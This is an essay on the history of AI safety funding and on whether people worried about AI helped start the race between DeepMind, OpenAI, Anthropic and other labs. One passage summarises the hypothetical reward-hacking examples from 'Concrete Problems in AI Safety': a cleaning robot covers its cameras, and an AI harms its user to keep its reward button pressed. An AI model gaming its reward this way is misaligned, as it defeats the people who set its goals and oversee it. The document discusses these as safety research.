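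The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was instead held back by lack of money. Its academic manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, said that its annual budget was about £700,000, which paid for 12 staff and covered several subjects besides AI (Beckstead, 2014, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*). A year and a half before the conversation, the institute had advertised one research post and found four applicants it wanted to hire, but had money for only one. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that finding talented people would become a bigger constraint if the institute suddenly received something like £2 million, but that a more systematic search could easily overcome it. Beckstead worked at the institute and warned that he might be biased in its favour.

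More than 80% of the institute's money came from academic and industry funders, who often wanted something in return. Bostrom and one colleague could spend almost all their time on what they thought most important, but the other researchers worked under fairly substantial constraints. So Oxford's name helped the institute raise money, but money for the research it most wanted to do was harder to raise.

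At nearly the same time, MIRI (until recently the Singularity Institute) had money it was not spending, while an Oxford institute turned away people it wanted. An Oxford post carried the university's name and could lead to another academic job, whereas MIRI was an independent charity. The contrast suggests that respectability largely decided who would apply, and that money ran short mainly at institutes that were already respectable. But these were only two employers, and they were looking for different people. MIRI wanted exceptional mathematicians, who are rare and have other offers.

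In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), held on 16 January, Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky how much money he would need to control before he started funding work on dangers such as engineered diseases and AI. Karnofsky replied that it was less than Good Ventures had. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky called existential risks "a great opportunity" for donors and said, "There's not nearly enough funding there." But he was talking about existential risks in general, and he wanted to look into other causes before deciding how neglected these risks were. A field can be badly underfunded for its importance and still have nobody suitable to hire.

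### Respectability and money arrive together

After the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, thousands of researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and within weeks of the conference Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk had already compared AI to a demon in October 2014, so he hardly needed convincing that it was dangerous. The signatures may have mattered more as a sign that serious people would take up the work. Either way, if his explanation was sincere, respectability helped bring in the money.

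The institute then invited proposals. About 300 researchers and groups asked for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), and 37 teams received $7.1 million. Karnofsky's colleagues helped to pay for this through the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell and Good Ventures had created. It gave $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund more of the good proposals, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* (2016).

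About a fifth of the $7.1 million went to a research centre under Bostrom, and MIRI received two grants totalling about $299,000. But many of the winners were established computer scientists with no previous connection to either institute. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University got $200,000 for AI systems that can detect anomalies, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon got the same amount for systems that can explain themselves. Stuart Russell received the largest grant for an individual project, $342,727. Even Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, received $24,950.

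This is the best evidence for Karnofsky's side of the argument. Academics came in large numbers once they had a reason to, without first having to become cause-neutral. It is weaker evidence that they had started worrying about advanced AI, because applying for a grant takes little effort and a researcher who already worked on checking software for errors could describe the same work as AI safety. The same risk applied to Muehlhauser's "trustworthy" programs.

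The applications also can't show whether the letter or the money attracted people. Some applicants may have been interested for years but unable to find funding, while others may have avoided the subject until leading researchers endorsed it. To separate the two effects, someone would have had to offer $7 million before the letter was published, or publish the letter without offering any money.

### Spending from 2013 to 2017

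In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the researcher Seb Farquhar estimated how much organisations spent on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines. His estimates begin in 2014. The table shows his totals alongside MIRI's revenue and spending from ProPublica, in millions of dollars.

| Year | MIRI's revenue | MIRI's spending | Spending by the whole field |
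|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | no estimate |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 3.28 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 6.56 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 10.5 (forecast) |

Farquhar left out mainstream computer science that might help with AI safety, because he could not easily judge its relevance or find its budgets. He called his forecast for 2017 "a very loose guess", and he based his figures for companies on conversations about how researchers divided their time. The field still clearly grew, since MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work in 2014 and more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI safety two years later.

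Growing interest encouraged MIRI to expand. In its next annual review, Bourgon (2016) attributes this growth to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference, and says it suggested MIRI could afford to hire sooner than planned. By 2017, however, MIRI was again taking in far more than it spent.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei, then at Google, and Steinhardt got to try their own approach in June 2016, when they and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper describes five ways a learning system might cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or cover its own cameras if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The other three problems are how people can supervise a system without checking everything it does, how it can try new things without causing a disaster,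 and how it should behave in settings unlike the one it was trained in.

In 2013, Yudkowsky had complained that people admired a theoretical design for an advanced AI without noticing that it might kill its user to keep its own reward button pressed. *Concrete Problems* made much the same point with the household robot and its covered cameras, suggested experiments that machine learning researchers could run, and argued that they could discuss such accidents usefully without invoking superintelligence. This approach was very close to what Steinhardt had recommended to Muehlhauser.

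*Timeline of AI safety* calls the paper a landmark and places it in the year that OpenAI's safety work accelerated. But in February 2017, eight months after it appeared, AI Impacts was still calling for more people in the AI community who could lead research on its agenda. The paper had helped make the subject respectable by describing it clearly, but it did not immediately supply people to run laboratories, and training a new research leader takes years whatever the budget.

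The paper also owed a lot to technical progress, apart from any change in culture or money. By 2016, neural networks could play games and recognise images, so researchers had real systems on which to study these failures. In 2013, they would have had much less to experiment with. Steinhardt had said that academics wait for the right tools, so part of what looked like prejudice before 2015 may have been ordinary scientific patience.

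### Later growth

Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and gave $5.5 million towards a new centre at Berkeley under Russell, its biggest grant in the field until then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced a gift of up to £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the largest in the history of the university's philosophy faculty. Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that the institute was spending around £1 million a year in early 2017. Money was no longer the obstacle, about six years after the institute had turned away three good applicants for lack of it. By the institute's own account, the faculty then stopped it from hiring or raising funds in 2020, four years before it closed, so an academic institution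 could evidently still hold the work back when money was available.

Much of the later growth happened outside universities. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, counts a record 24 new organisations in 2024 and notes that some now take money from investors who expect a return. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that one nonprofit, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent $8.2 million that year, more than Farquhar's estimate for the entire field in 2016. But ChatGPT had been out for more than a year by 2024, so this growth fits Amodei's watershed at least as well as it fits a theory about donors.

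In the early years of growth, spending also rose faster than the number of people. Farquhar estimated that a safety researcher at a company cost about $300,000 a year, including computing, and that a lightly funded researcher who moved from a nonprofit to OpenAI might cost roughly ten times as much as before. In 2016, several of the field's key researchers left nonprofits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI, which could offer them money, respectability and the most capable AI systems to study.

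## Did people worried about AI found the companies that now race?

The safety researchers who moved to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016 went to work for people who had already called AI a danger to humanity. People with similar fears later founded Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Critics treat these founders' fears as the best evidence that concern speeds up the race, but a founder who fears AI may also want to get rich, make a great discovery or beat a particular rival. Private messages from the time are a better guide to these motives than later interviews, and the most are available from OpenAI's founders because their dispute ended up in court.

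### DeepMind

In 2010, the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis was looking for money to build a machine that could do anything the brain could do, but few investors cared about AI. Metz, Weise and colleagues report in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel's firm put £1.4 million into DeepMind, the company Hassabis co-founded with Shane Legg. Hassabis and Legg had both spoken in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky and Thiel had helped to start in 2006.

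Yudkowsky's role is clear, but Thiel's investment in DeepMind is weak evidence that he was worried about AI. According to *Book review*, an online discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel was comfortable investing partly because so few others wanted to. Jaan Tallinn, who did fear AI, invested only in the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

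A year after DeepMind began, Legg called AI his biggest worry for the century. Hassabis's motives are harder to determine. Mallaby portrays him as a man who wants to understand reality better than Newton or Einstein did, and who identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy commander in a science fiction novel about a war with aliens. Hassabis imagined gathering the best scientists at a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence. The plan was meant to avoid a race, but someone who hoped to outdo Newton would probably have worked on AI even without such a plan.

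Hassabis's warnings attracted one important investor, Elon Musk. Over lunch at SpaceX in about 2012, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had never thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. By Mallaby's account, Musk then bragged about the investment to Larry Page of Google, which may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind.

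Competition for researchers had begun by then. In late 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned themselves after publishing a striking result in image recognition. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind all bid, and Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million so that he could work for Google. Hassabis decided that DeepMind could not compete for talent on its own. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million and agreed not to use its technology for military purposes and to have an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. The founders turned down the higher offer partly for the sake of safety, and partly because Hassabis expected Google to supply the computing power he needed.

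### OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get startup-like pay if it worked. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

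Concern, rivalry and money all appear in that short email. Altman began by asking whether to stop AI, which he would hardly have done if he expected it to be harmless. That same year, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he did not explain in the email why Google would be worse than anyone else. A month later, he told Musk that the aim was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed power seemed safest.

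In the June email, Altman also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way, partly because he thought more people would support it then. Musk agreed to everything. Both men considered AI a threat to humanity, but they put off publicly calling for constraints until they had launched a competitor.

Musk traces his break with Google to a party in Napa Valley in July 2015, where he told Page that machines would destroy humanity and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk later described the insult as "the last straw". The argument may have made him more determined, but Altman had proposed the project that became OpenAI weeks before. In August, Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. Hassabis later felt that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans against him.

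Once OpenAI existed, the founders wrote about DeepMind constantly. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to provide whatever others did not. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and each member of the founding team got a $100,000 raise. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

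In these emails, Musk worries mostly about who would control advanced AI, which gives a person a reason to build it first. He had also expressed a fear that nobody could control it, but that fear doesn't give a person the same reason.

Money seems to have mattered less to the first researchers than it did in the founders' later negotiations. One researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while members of OpenAI's founding team got $275,000 and a small share in Y Combinator's stock. By the summer of 2017, the founders had decided that they needed far more money for computers, and probably a for-profit company to raise it. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control of the company. In September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, told him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms could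 make him the dictator. They admitted in the same email that the hope of a financial return had been driving their own decisions.

Brockman was blunter in his private notes that month, writing "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He was writing for himself, so the notes are good evidence that he cared about money. But he was apparently considering the risk of dictatorship at the same time, so the notes aren't evidence that his worries about it were fake.

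Musk left the board in February 2018. Two months later, Altman sent him a draft charter that committed OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. According to the draft, OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In 2019, after setting up a for-profit arm, OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft.

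Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit he had funded. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury unanimously found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not settle whether the founders meant what they wrote about safety. The emails are also a selection, because each side had reasons to publish the ones that embarrassed the other.

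### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a large language model, which is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce writing. He thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, and left after that failed. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021. They were concerned enough about AI to give up their jobs, but they were also in a struggle over who should run OpenAI.

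People worried about AI also supplied Anthropic's early money. Tallinn put in $25 million and led a first round of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn's impression is that the founders did not want investors' demands for profit to strongly influence their early strategy. Anthropic is therefore the clearest case among the five companies of concern about AI leading people to create a competitor.

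Its founders defended this by calling for a race to the top, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and so pushes its rivals to compete on safety. If customers and researchers prefer the careful company, the others have to copy its precautions to keep up. The company can also test safety methods on capable models and show governments which precautions are practical. All of this requires good products, because rivals don't have to copy a company that is failing.

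Rivals did follow Anthropic at least once. In September 2023, it published a "responsible scaling policy", which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own. But the British government had asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI summit that autumn, so OpenAI and DeepMind may have been responding to the government as much as to Anthropic.

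A year earlier, however, Anthropic seems to have hurried a rival even while holding back. It had a version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out, but offered it only as a private preview. Mallaby reports that OpenAI then released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. If he is right, Anthropic's ability to compete was enough to make OpenAI hurry, though a rumour about Google might have had the same effect.

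Supporters have also disagreed about what Anthropic promised. Moskovitz reportedly believed it had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capability. Some employees later told a critic that this had been a general priority at one time but never an explicit commitment. This matters in judging the founders, because a company that stays slightly behind the leader adds less to a race than one that tries to overtake it.

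### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In early 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He announced xAI four months later. He had incorporated it in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date, so the letter's failure cannot have been his reason for founding the company.

Musk may have wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up, or he may have been willing to accept a pause that applied to everyone while preparing for the likely case that there would not be one. The dates fit both explanations. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* describes xAI as a competitor to OpenAI, as OpenAI's lawyers did at the trial. Musk later merged xAI into a trillion-dollar conglomerate, although he had often said he feared a big corporation controlling AI. By then, concern about AI explained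 much less of what he did than it had in 2015.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not distort the work. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Amodei had earlier left OpenAI over much the same problem and also started another company.

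In most of these stories, people worried about AI did not trust each other. Musk and Altman did not trust Hassabis and Google, Sutskever and Brockman did not trust Musk, and Amodei did not trust Altman. Hassabis had hoped for a single careful project, but by June 2026 he was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and a possible "race to the bottom", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

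### The case against them

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres argues that no group has done more to accelerate the AI race than the people who say it could kill everyone, and thinks it plausible that without them there would be no race. The leading example is Tallinn, who calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century and was one of the first to sign the 2023 pause letter, yet invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Torres compares such people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain.

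Torres's case also includes influences other than money. Yudkowsky ran a mailing list from 2001 whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and Legg posted to it. Yudkowsky's later website, LessWrong, made advanced AI a serious subject for thousands of readers when most academics avoided it. Torres thinks DeepMind might not have started when it did without the Singularity Summit.

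Altman agreed with some of this in 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman knows better than almost anyone why he started OpenAI, but he was teasing a critic, and Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the published emails from 2015. Yudkowsky's influence may have been mostly indirect, through ideas Altman and Musk had already absorbed.

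Yudkowsky has criticized OpenAI as harshly as Torres has. He wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. In Yudkowsky's view, people building AI had begun to cooperate, and Musk made it about who would get the prize.

*Should AI Be Open*, an essay from December 2015, criticised the OpenAI founders' idea that spreading AI widely would make it safe. Its main argument was that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build an unsafe machine. A correspondent sent the essay to Musk, and Sutskever replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. In July 2017, Sutskever reported that DeepMind, the rival OpenAI had been set up to beat, had used one of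 OpenAI's algorithms for its own results.

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety projects, made the most detailed case against Anthropic's founders. He argues that the damage began while they were at OpenAI. In January 2020, Amodei and several colleagues who later joined him at Anthropic published their finding that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whose book on OpenAI Ellen relies on, Amodei then insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, although many colleagues doubted the idea would work and some wanted to expand more gradually. Ellen calculates that in three years the group increased the computing power used for its models about 10,000-fold.

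Investors value a predictable gain much more than a possible one. henryaj argues that without the research on scaling, nobody would have wanted to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model. Amodei and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, had also helped to invent a method of training AI from human judgements of its answers. They developed it as a safety technique, but it turned a program that continued text into a useful assistant.

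One excuse Ellen considers for this work is that somebody else would have done it soon. He answers that Google's executives refused to spend heavily on language models even after seeing GPT-3. Another is that careful people had to build the models first to make them safe before anyone released them. But OpenAI quickly sold access to GPT-3, which Amodei had apparently not intended, and competitors could learn from the published papers how to build their own models.

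The third excuse is the "hardware overhang" argument. It holds that if developers wait while chips improve, someone may later use all the accumulated computing power at once and make a sudden, dangerous leap, so advancing steadily is safer. Ellen replies that anybody in a hurry can say this. Altman used the argument and later sought huge investments in chip manufacturing, which would increase the computing power available for the next leap.

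Ellen grants that Anthropic has released its models less recklessly than OpenAI, but he thinks that scaling up GPT and then founding a competitor each sped up AI development so much that nothing else the founders did could compensate. That conclusion depends on his belief that their safety research achieved little, which many researchers would dispute. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong, including some from Hao, and that he himself would have quit years earlier if he agreed with the rest.

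### What the investors and founders reply

Tallinn replied to Ellen that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative worlds he could imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they had other companies founded by people from OpenAI, and the founders might have got a better price. His returns pay for grants to AI safety work, which is most needed if AI advances quickly. He accepted that the criticism was fair if one judges the policy of everyone who reasons as he does, and said he was open to improving his own policy.

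Tallinn is probably right that a venture capitalist could have replaced his $25 million. By 2021 GPT-3 had made its creators famous, and Amazon and Google later invested a total of $6 billion in Anthropic. But an investment from someone with Tallinn's reputation also signals approval, which would have been harder to replace. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, declined to invest partly because he did not want to signal that he approved of Anthropic's plans. Tallinn conceded that investors known for their concern about AI might have helped with early recruitment, although he was unsure.

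The reply also leaves out the founders. Even if Anthropic could have replaced every investor, that doesn't show that someone else would have taken Amodei's place. Another defence, which does cover founders, is that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the main result may be that less worried people build it only slightly later. The strength of this defence depends on how long the delay would be and how much influence worried employees have.

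Another reply is that better computers made the race likely no matter who took part. The bidding for Hinton supports this, since it shows that large companies were already paying enormous sums for AI researchers in 2012, three years before OpenAI existed. Sutskever argued in July 2017 that the oldest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed faster hardware. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that rivals could copy any published improvement almost immediately.

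Both men were seeking support for a proposal. Sutskever was asking for thousands of chips, and Karpathy was recommending that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla. Later events have largely supported them on hardware, but while cheap computing makes a technology possible, it doesn't determine who will pursue it or how hard. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. The reviewer is unconvinced, because most of the book's evidence suggests that Musk and Altman started it for reasons unrelated to competition with China, the usual justification.

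### Suppose nobody had founded OpenAI

A nonprofit like OpenAI would probably not have started in 2015 without concern about AI, though ambition and rivalry also shaped it from the beginning. If Musk had ignored Altman's email in May 2015, Altman might have found another backer, but few billionaires were frightened enough of Google's AI to offer to cover whatever others did not give towards $1 billion. Musk estimates that he provided almost all of the earliest funding. It is harder to say how much later something like ChatGPT would have appeared without OpenAI.

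Google was the obvious candidate to build a much bigger language model. Its researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, in 2017. Sutskever estimated that year that one Google laboratory had about 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. The expansion would cost at most $12 million for equipment and about half that to run for a year. Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu could easily have afforded this, so the difference was OpenAI's conviction that such a model was worth building.

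The others were slow to acquire it. DeepMind's leaders dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force and underrated scaling in about 2019. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, reportedly failed to persuade its executives to invest heavily in language models after GPT-3. Bill Gates, who no longer ran Microsoft but kept in touch with it, doubted that such models could work until August 2022, when he watched GPT-4 answer 59 of 60 questions correctly in an advanced biology test. Hao argues that Chinese companies would not have gone first either.

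But without OpenAI, its researchers would have worked somewhere else. Sutskever came from Google, and Amodei was working there as late as June 2016. If they had stayed, the people who most believed in scaling would have been at the company with the most chips. They might have persuaded Google to pursue scaling sooner, or they might have spent years arguing with managers who were afraid of embarrassing the search business.

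Suppose four other companies could have built and released a similar chatbot, and each had a 15% chance of deciding to do so in any given year. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would act in a year is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, and the average wait is roughly two years. If each had only a 5% chance, the average wait is more than five years. The companies' decisions were not independent, because their executives shared the same doubts, and that makes a long delay more likely. Falling prices make a long delay less likely, because they add to the number of companies able to build one every year.

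Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. On this evidence, a range of one to four years seems reasonable. One year would be right if Google's own researchers would soon have won the argument, and four if its executives would have gone on refusing until computing became cheap enough for a newcomer. Several other companies had models comparable to GPT-3 by the end of 2021, about a year and a half after OpenAI announced it, but they had OpenAI's results to follow, so this is weak evidence for a shorter range.

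Internal documents could narrow the estimate of how long development would have been delayed without OpenAI. The most useful would be Google's budget requests for language models from 2018 to 2022, with the reasons executives gave for refusing them. If researchers were asking for a model the size of GPT-3 before OpenAI announced one, the delay would probably have been short. If they began asking afterwards and cited GPT-3 as their reason, OpenAI's influence was larger. Google's reviews of its unreleased chatbots would show whether it held them back because they weren't good enough or because it was unwilling to risk releasing them.

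If Google had built an equally capable model and kept it private, research would have continued without the sudden public enthusiasm and investment that ChatGPT caused. Before ChatGPT, companies had generally been cautious about releasing new models. Five months after its release, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

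## Why might spreading concern speed a race up, and why might it slow one down?

Altman, Musk and Amodei all feared advanced AI and started companies to build it. Yudkowsky and Grace also feared it, but concluded that people should try not to build it. A warning speeds up or slows down a race only after several steps, and most of the arguments on both sides are about whether one of those steps fails.

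### From a warning to a new competitor

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a potent idea can increase risk even when the idea is already in print. He calls this an attention hazard. For example, the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs.

Warnings about AI could speed up the race by attracting investors. A rich person who had thought of AI as software for sorting photographs might hear that machines may soon outthink humanity, and come to see AI as the most powerful technology in history. If the danger seemed remote to him, he might fund a laboratory that he would otherwise have ignored.

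Warnings can speed up the race by alerting people to AI's power, but only if those people would otherwise have overlooked it. Many would have in 2005, when the argument circulated mainly on mailing lists, but a good chatbot now does more than any warning to show people how powerful AI is. As AI becomes familiar, this hazard should therefore shrink, while silence should do more harm because it leaves the public hearing only from people with something to sell. Karnofsky thinks even the early warnings were worth it. He imagines that without them there might be more time before dangerous AI arrives, but almost nobody would be aware of the risk or working on it, which he considers worse.

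Other people accept the whole warning and still hurry, because they want someone careful to build advanced AI before someone reckless or tyrannical does. Grace wrote in 2022 that someone who fears a machine that will seize the world and annihilate humanity may respond by trying to build one that seizes the world sooner without destroying it.

Nearly all developers can see themselves as the careful ones. If ten laboratories each hurry because they believe they are the most careful, at least nine are wrong. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them knows that sprinting might break the ice, but bets that he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might also sprint.

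The reasoning also depends on advanced AI being inevitable. David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, disputed this on 2 February 2026 before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2026). He said the main American argument against stopping is that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. He called this false, because very few suppliers can make the most advanced chips and governments could control those suppliers or even close the factories. This shows that a halt is physically possible, but not that governments would agree to one. A company director who expects them to refuse can still think it makes sense to continue.

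### When a rival is listening

A warning can also speed up a race by alarming a foreign government. Suppose American officials become convinced that advanced AI is dangerous and announce that the United States must build it first so that it is built safely. Chinese officials have little reason to believe that safety is the motive, since a country that wanted to dominate them would say the same thing. They invest more in AI to protect themselves, and the Americans then cite that investment as proof that they were right to hurry.

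*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that an us-versus-them framing wins government support for AI but also gives China a reason to join a risky race. Werner writes that over the previous two years, the leading laboratories and their investors had moved from talking about benefits for all humanity to describing AI development as a zero-sum game.

However, that framing differs from concern about AI. A government that had never heard of extinction risk would still want AI for its army and its economy, and its rivals would still monitor its data centres. Warnings that nobody can control advanced AI might even reassure a rival, because an uncontrollable system is useless for conquest. This route therefore depends specifically on warnings that the wrong country will own advanced AI.

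### "Doomsaying is great marketing"

Some critics think talk of extinction is mostly good for business. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued this in Undark after hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote. He argued that people who believe AI could end humanity also believe it has enormous potential, and any company, agency or teacher not using it begins to fear being left behind. Countries can have the same fear, and Calo imagined American policymakers concluding that too little investment or too much regulation could let China win.

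Calo offered another motive, which was that worrying about a hypothetical catastrophe costs a company much less than fixing the errors, bias and energy use of its existing products. He predicted that "mitigating" extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. But he knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely concerned.

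Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were essentially saying "hold me back!" and called this bluffing, though he told the magazine that most of them meant well. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the statement, described it as a "coming out" for the many people in the field who had been worried in private.

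Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had initiated the statement, and he also answered the critics there. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he says that the idea of a "corporate PR stunt" is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mostly desperate because they believe they are a few years from building something that scares them. In his view, they would like somebody to defuse the race but mistakenly believe that nobody can.

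Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a chief executive's motives are not evidence of how a superintelligent machine would behave, so the danger could be real even if talking about it were profitable. They say they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei, before he joined the company, against scaling up AI. They think AI companies routinely play down the danger. When Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015.

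Altman's omission is evidence against the view that the warnings are advertising, although a company might have good reason to frighten investors while reassuring the people who could regulate it. The history that Krueger, Yudkowsky and Soares describe is stronger evidence, and it shows that companies did not invent the danger to sell chatbots.

But a warning can attract money even if everyone who gives it is sincere, because an investor may conclude that AI must be very powerful if such clever people fear it. It is unclear how often this happens. Calo named no investor who reasoned this way, and anyone considering a large investment can learn more from a demonstration or a sales report. Warnings also raise the prospect of lawsuits and regulation, which investors usually dislike.

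### Safety research that also improves AI

Concern about AI leads people to fund safety research, and some of that research makes AI more capable. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky raised this worry with Karnofsky in 2013. Yudkowsky said he would find Karnofsky's plan for a large academic field more attractive if he could picture how everyone would learn to build a safe AI without anyone having learned to build an ordinary one five years earlier.

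In the transcript MIRI (2014) published, Amodei recalled Yudkowsky suggesting that attempts to make science more honest might be harmful because they would speed up AI more than AI safety. Amodei and Steinhardt were working on such attempts. Yudkowsky replied that it was harder to argue that those attempts in particular would be harmful.

Safety work could also speed up the race by making AI easier to sell. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told the Canadian committee that the main barrier to wider use of AI is that people do not trust it. If he is right, a technique that makes AI more reliable will bring in customers, whose money will pay for the next model. Training AI on human judgements of its answers seems to have had this effect. Aguirre, however, wants companies to build reliable tools for particular jobs and give up on machines that replace people altogether.

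Not all safety research carries this risk. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does little to improve the model, and if it can, the company or a regulator has a reason to stop. Keeping research secret also has a drawback, because it leaves the work to a handful of people. Someone worried about speeding up AI therefore has good reason to be selective about research projects, but little reason to stop warning people.

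### Why the winner might lose

Concern could slow a race if it persuaded leaders that they were in danger themselves. Being the first to build an AI that nobody can control would not protect them, so a president or chief executive who believed this would look for ways to slow everyone down.

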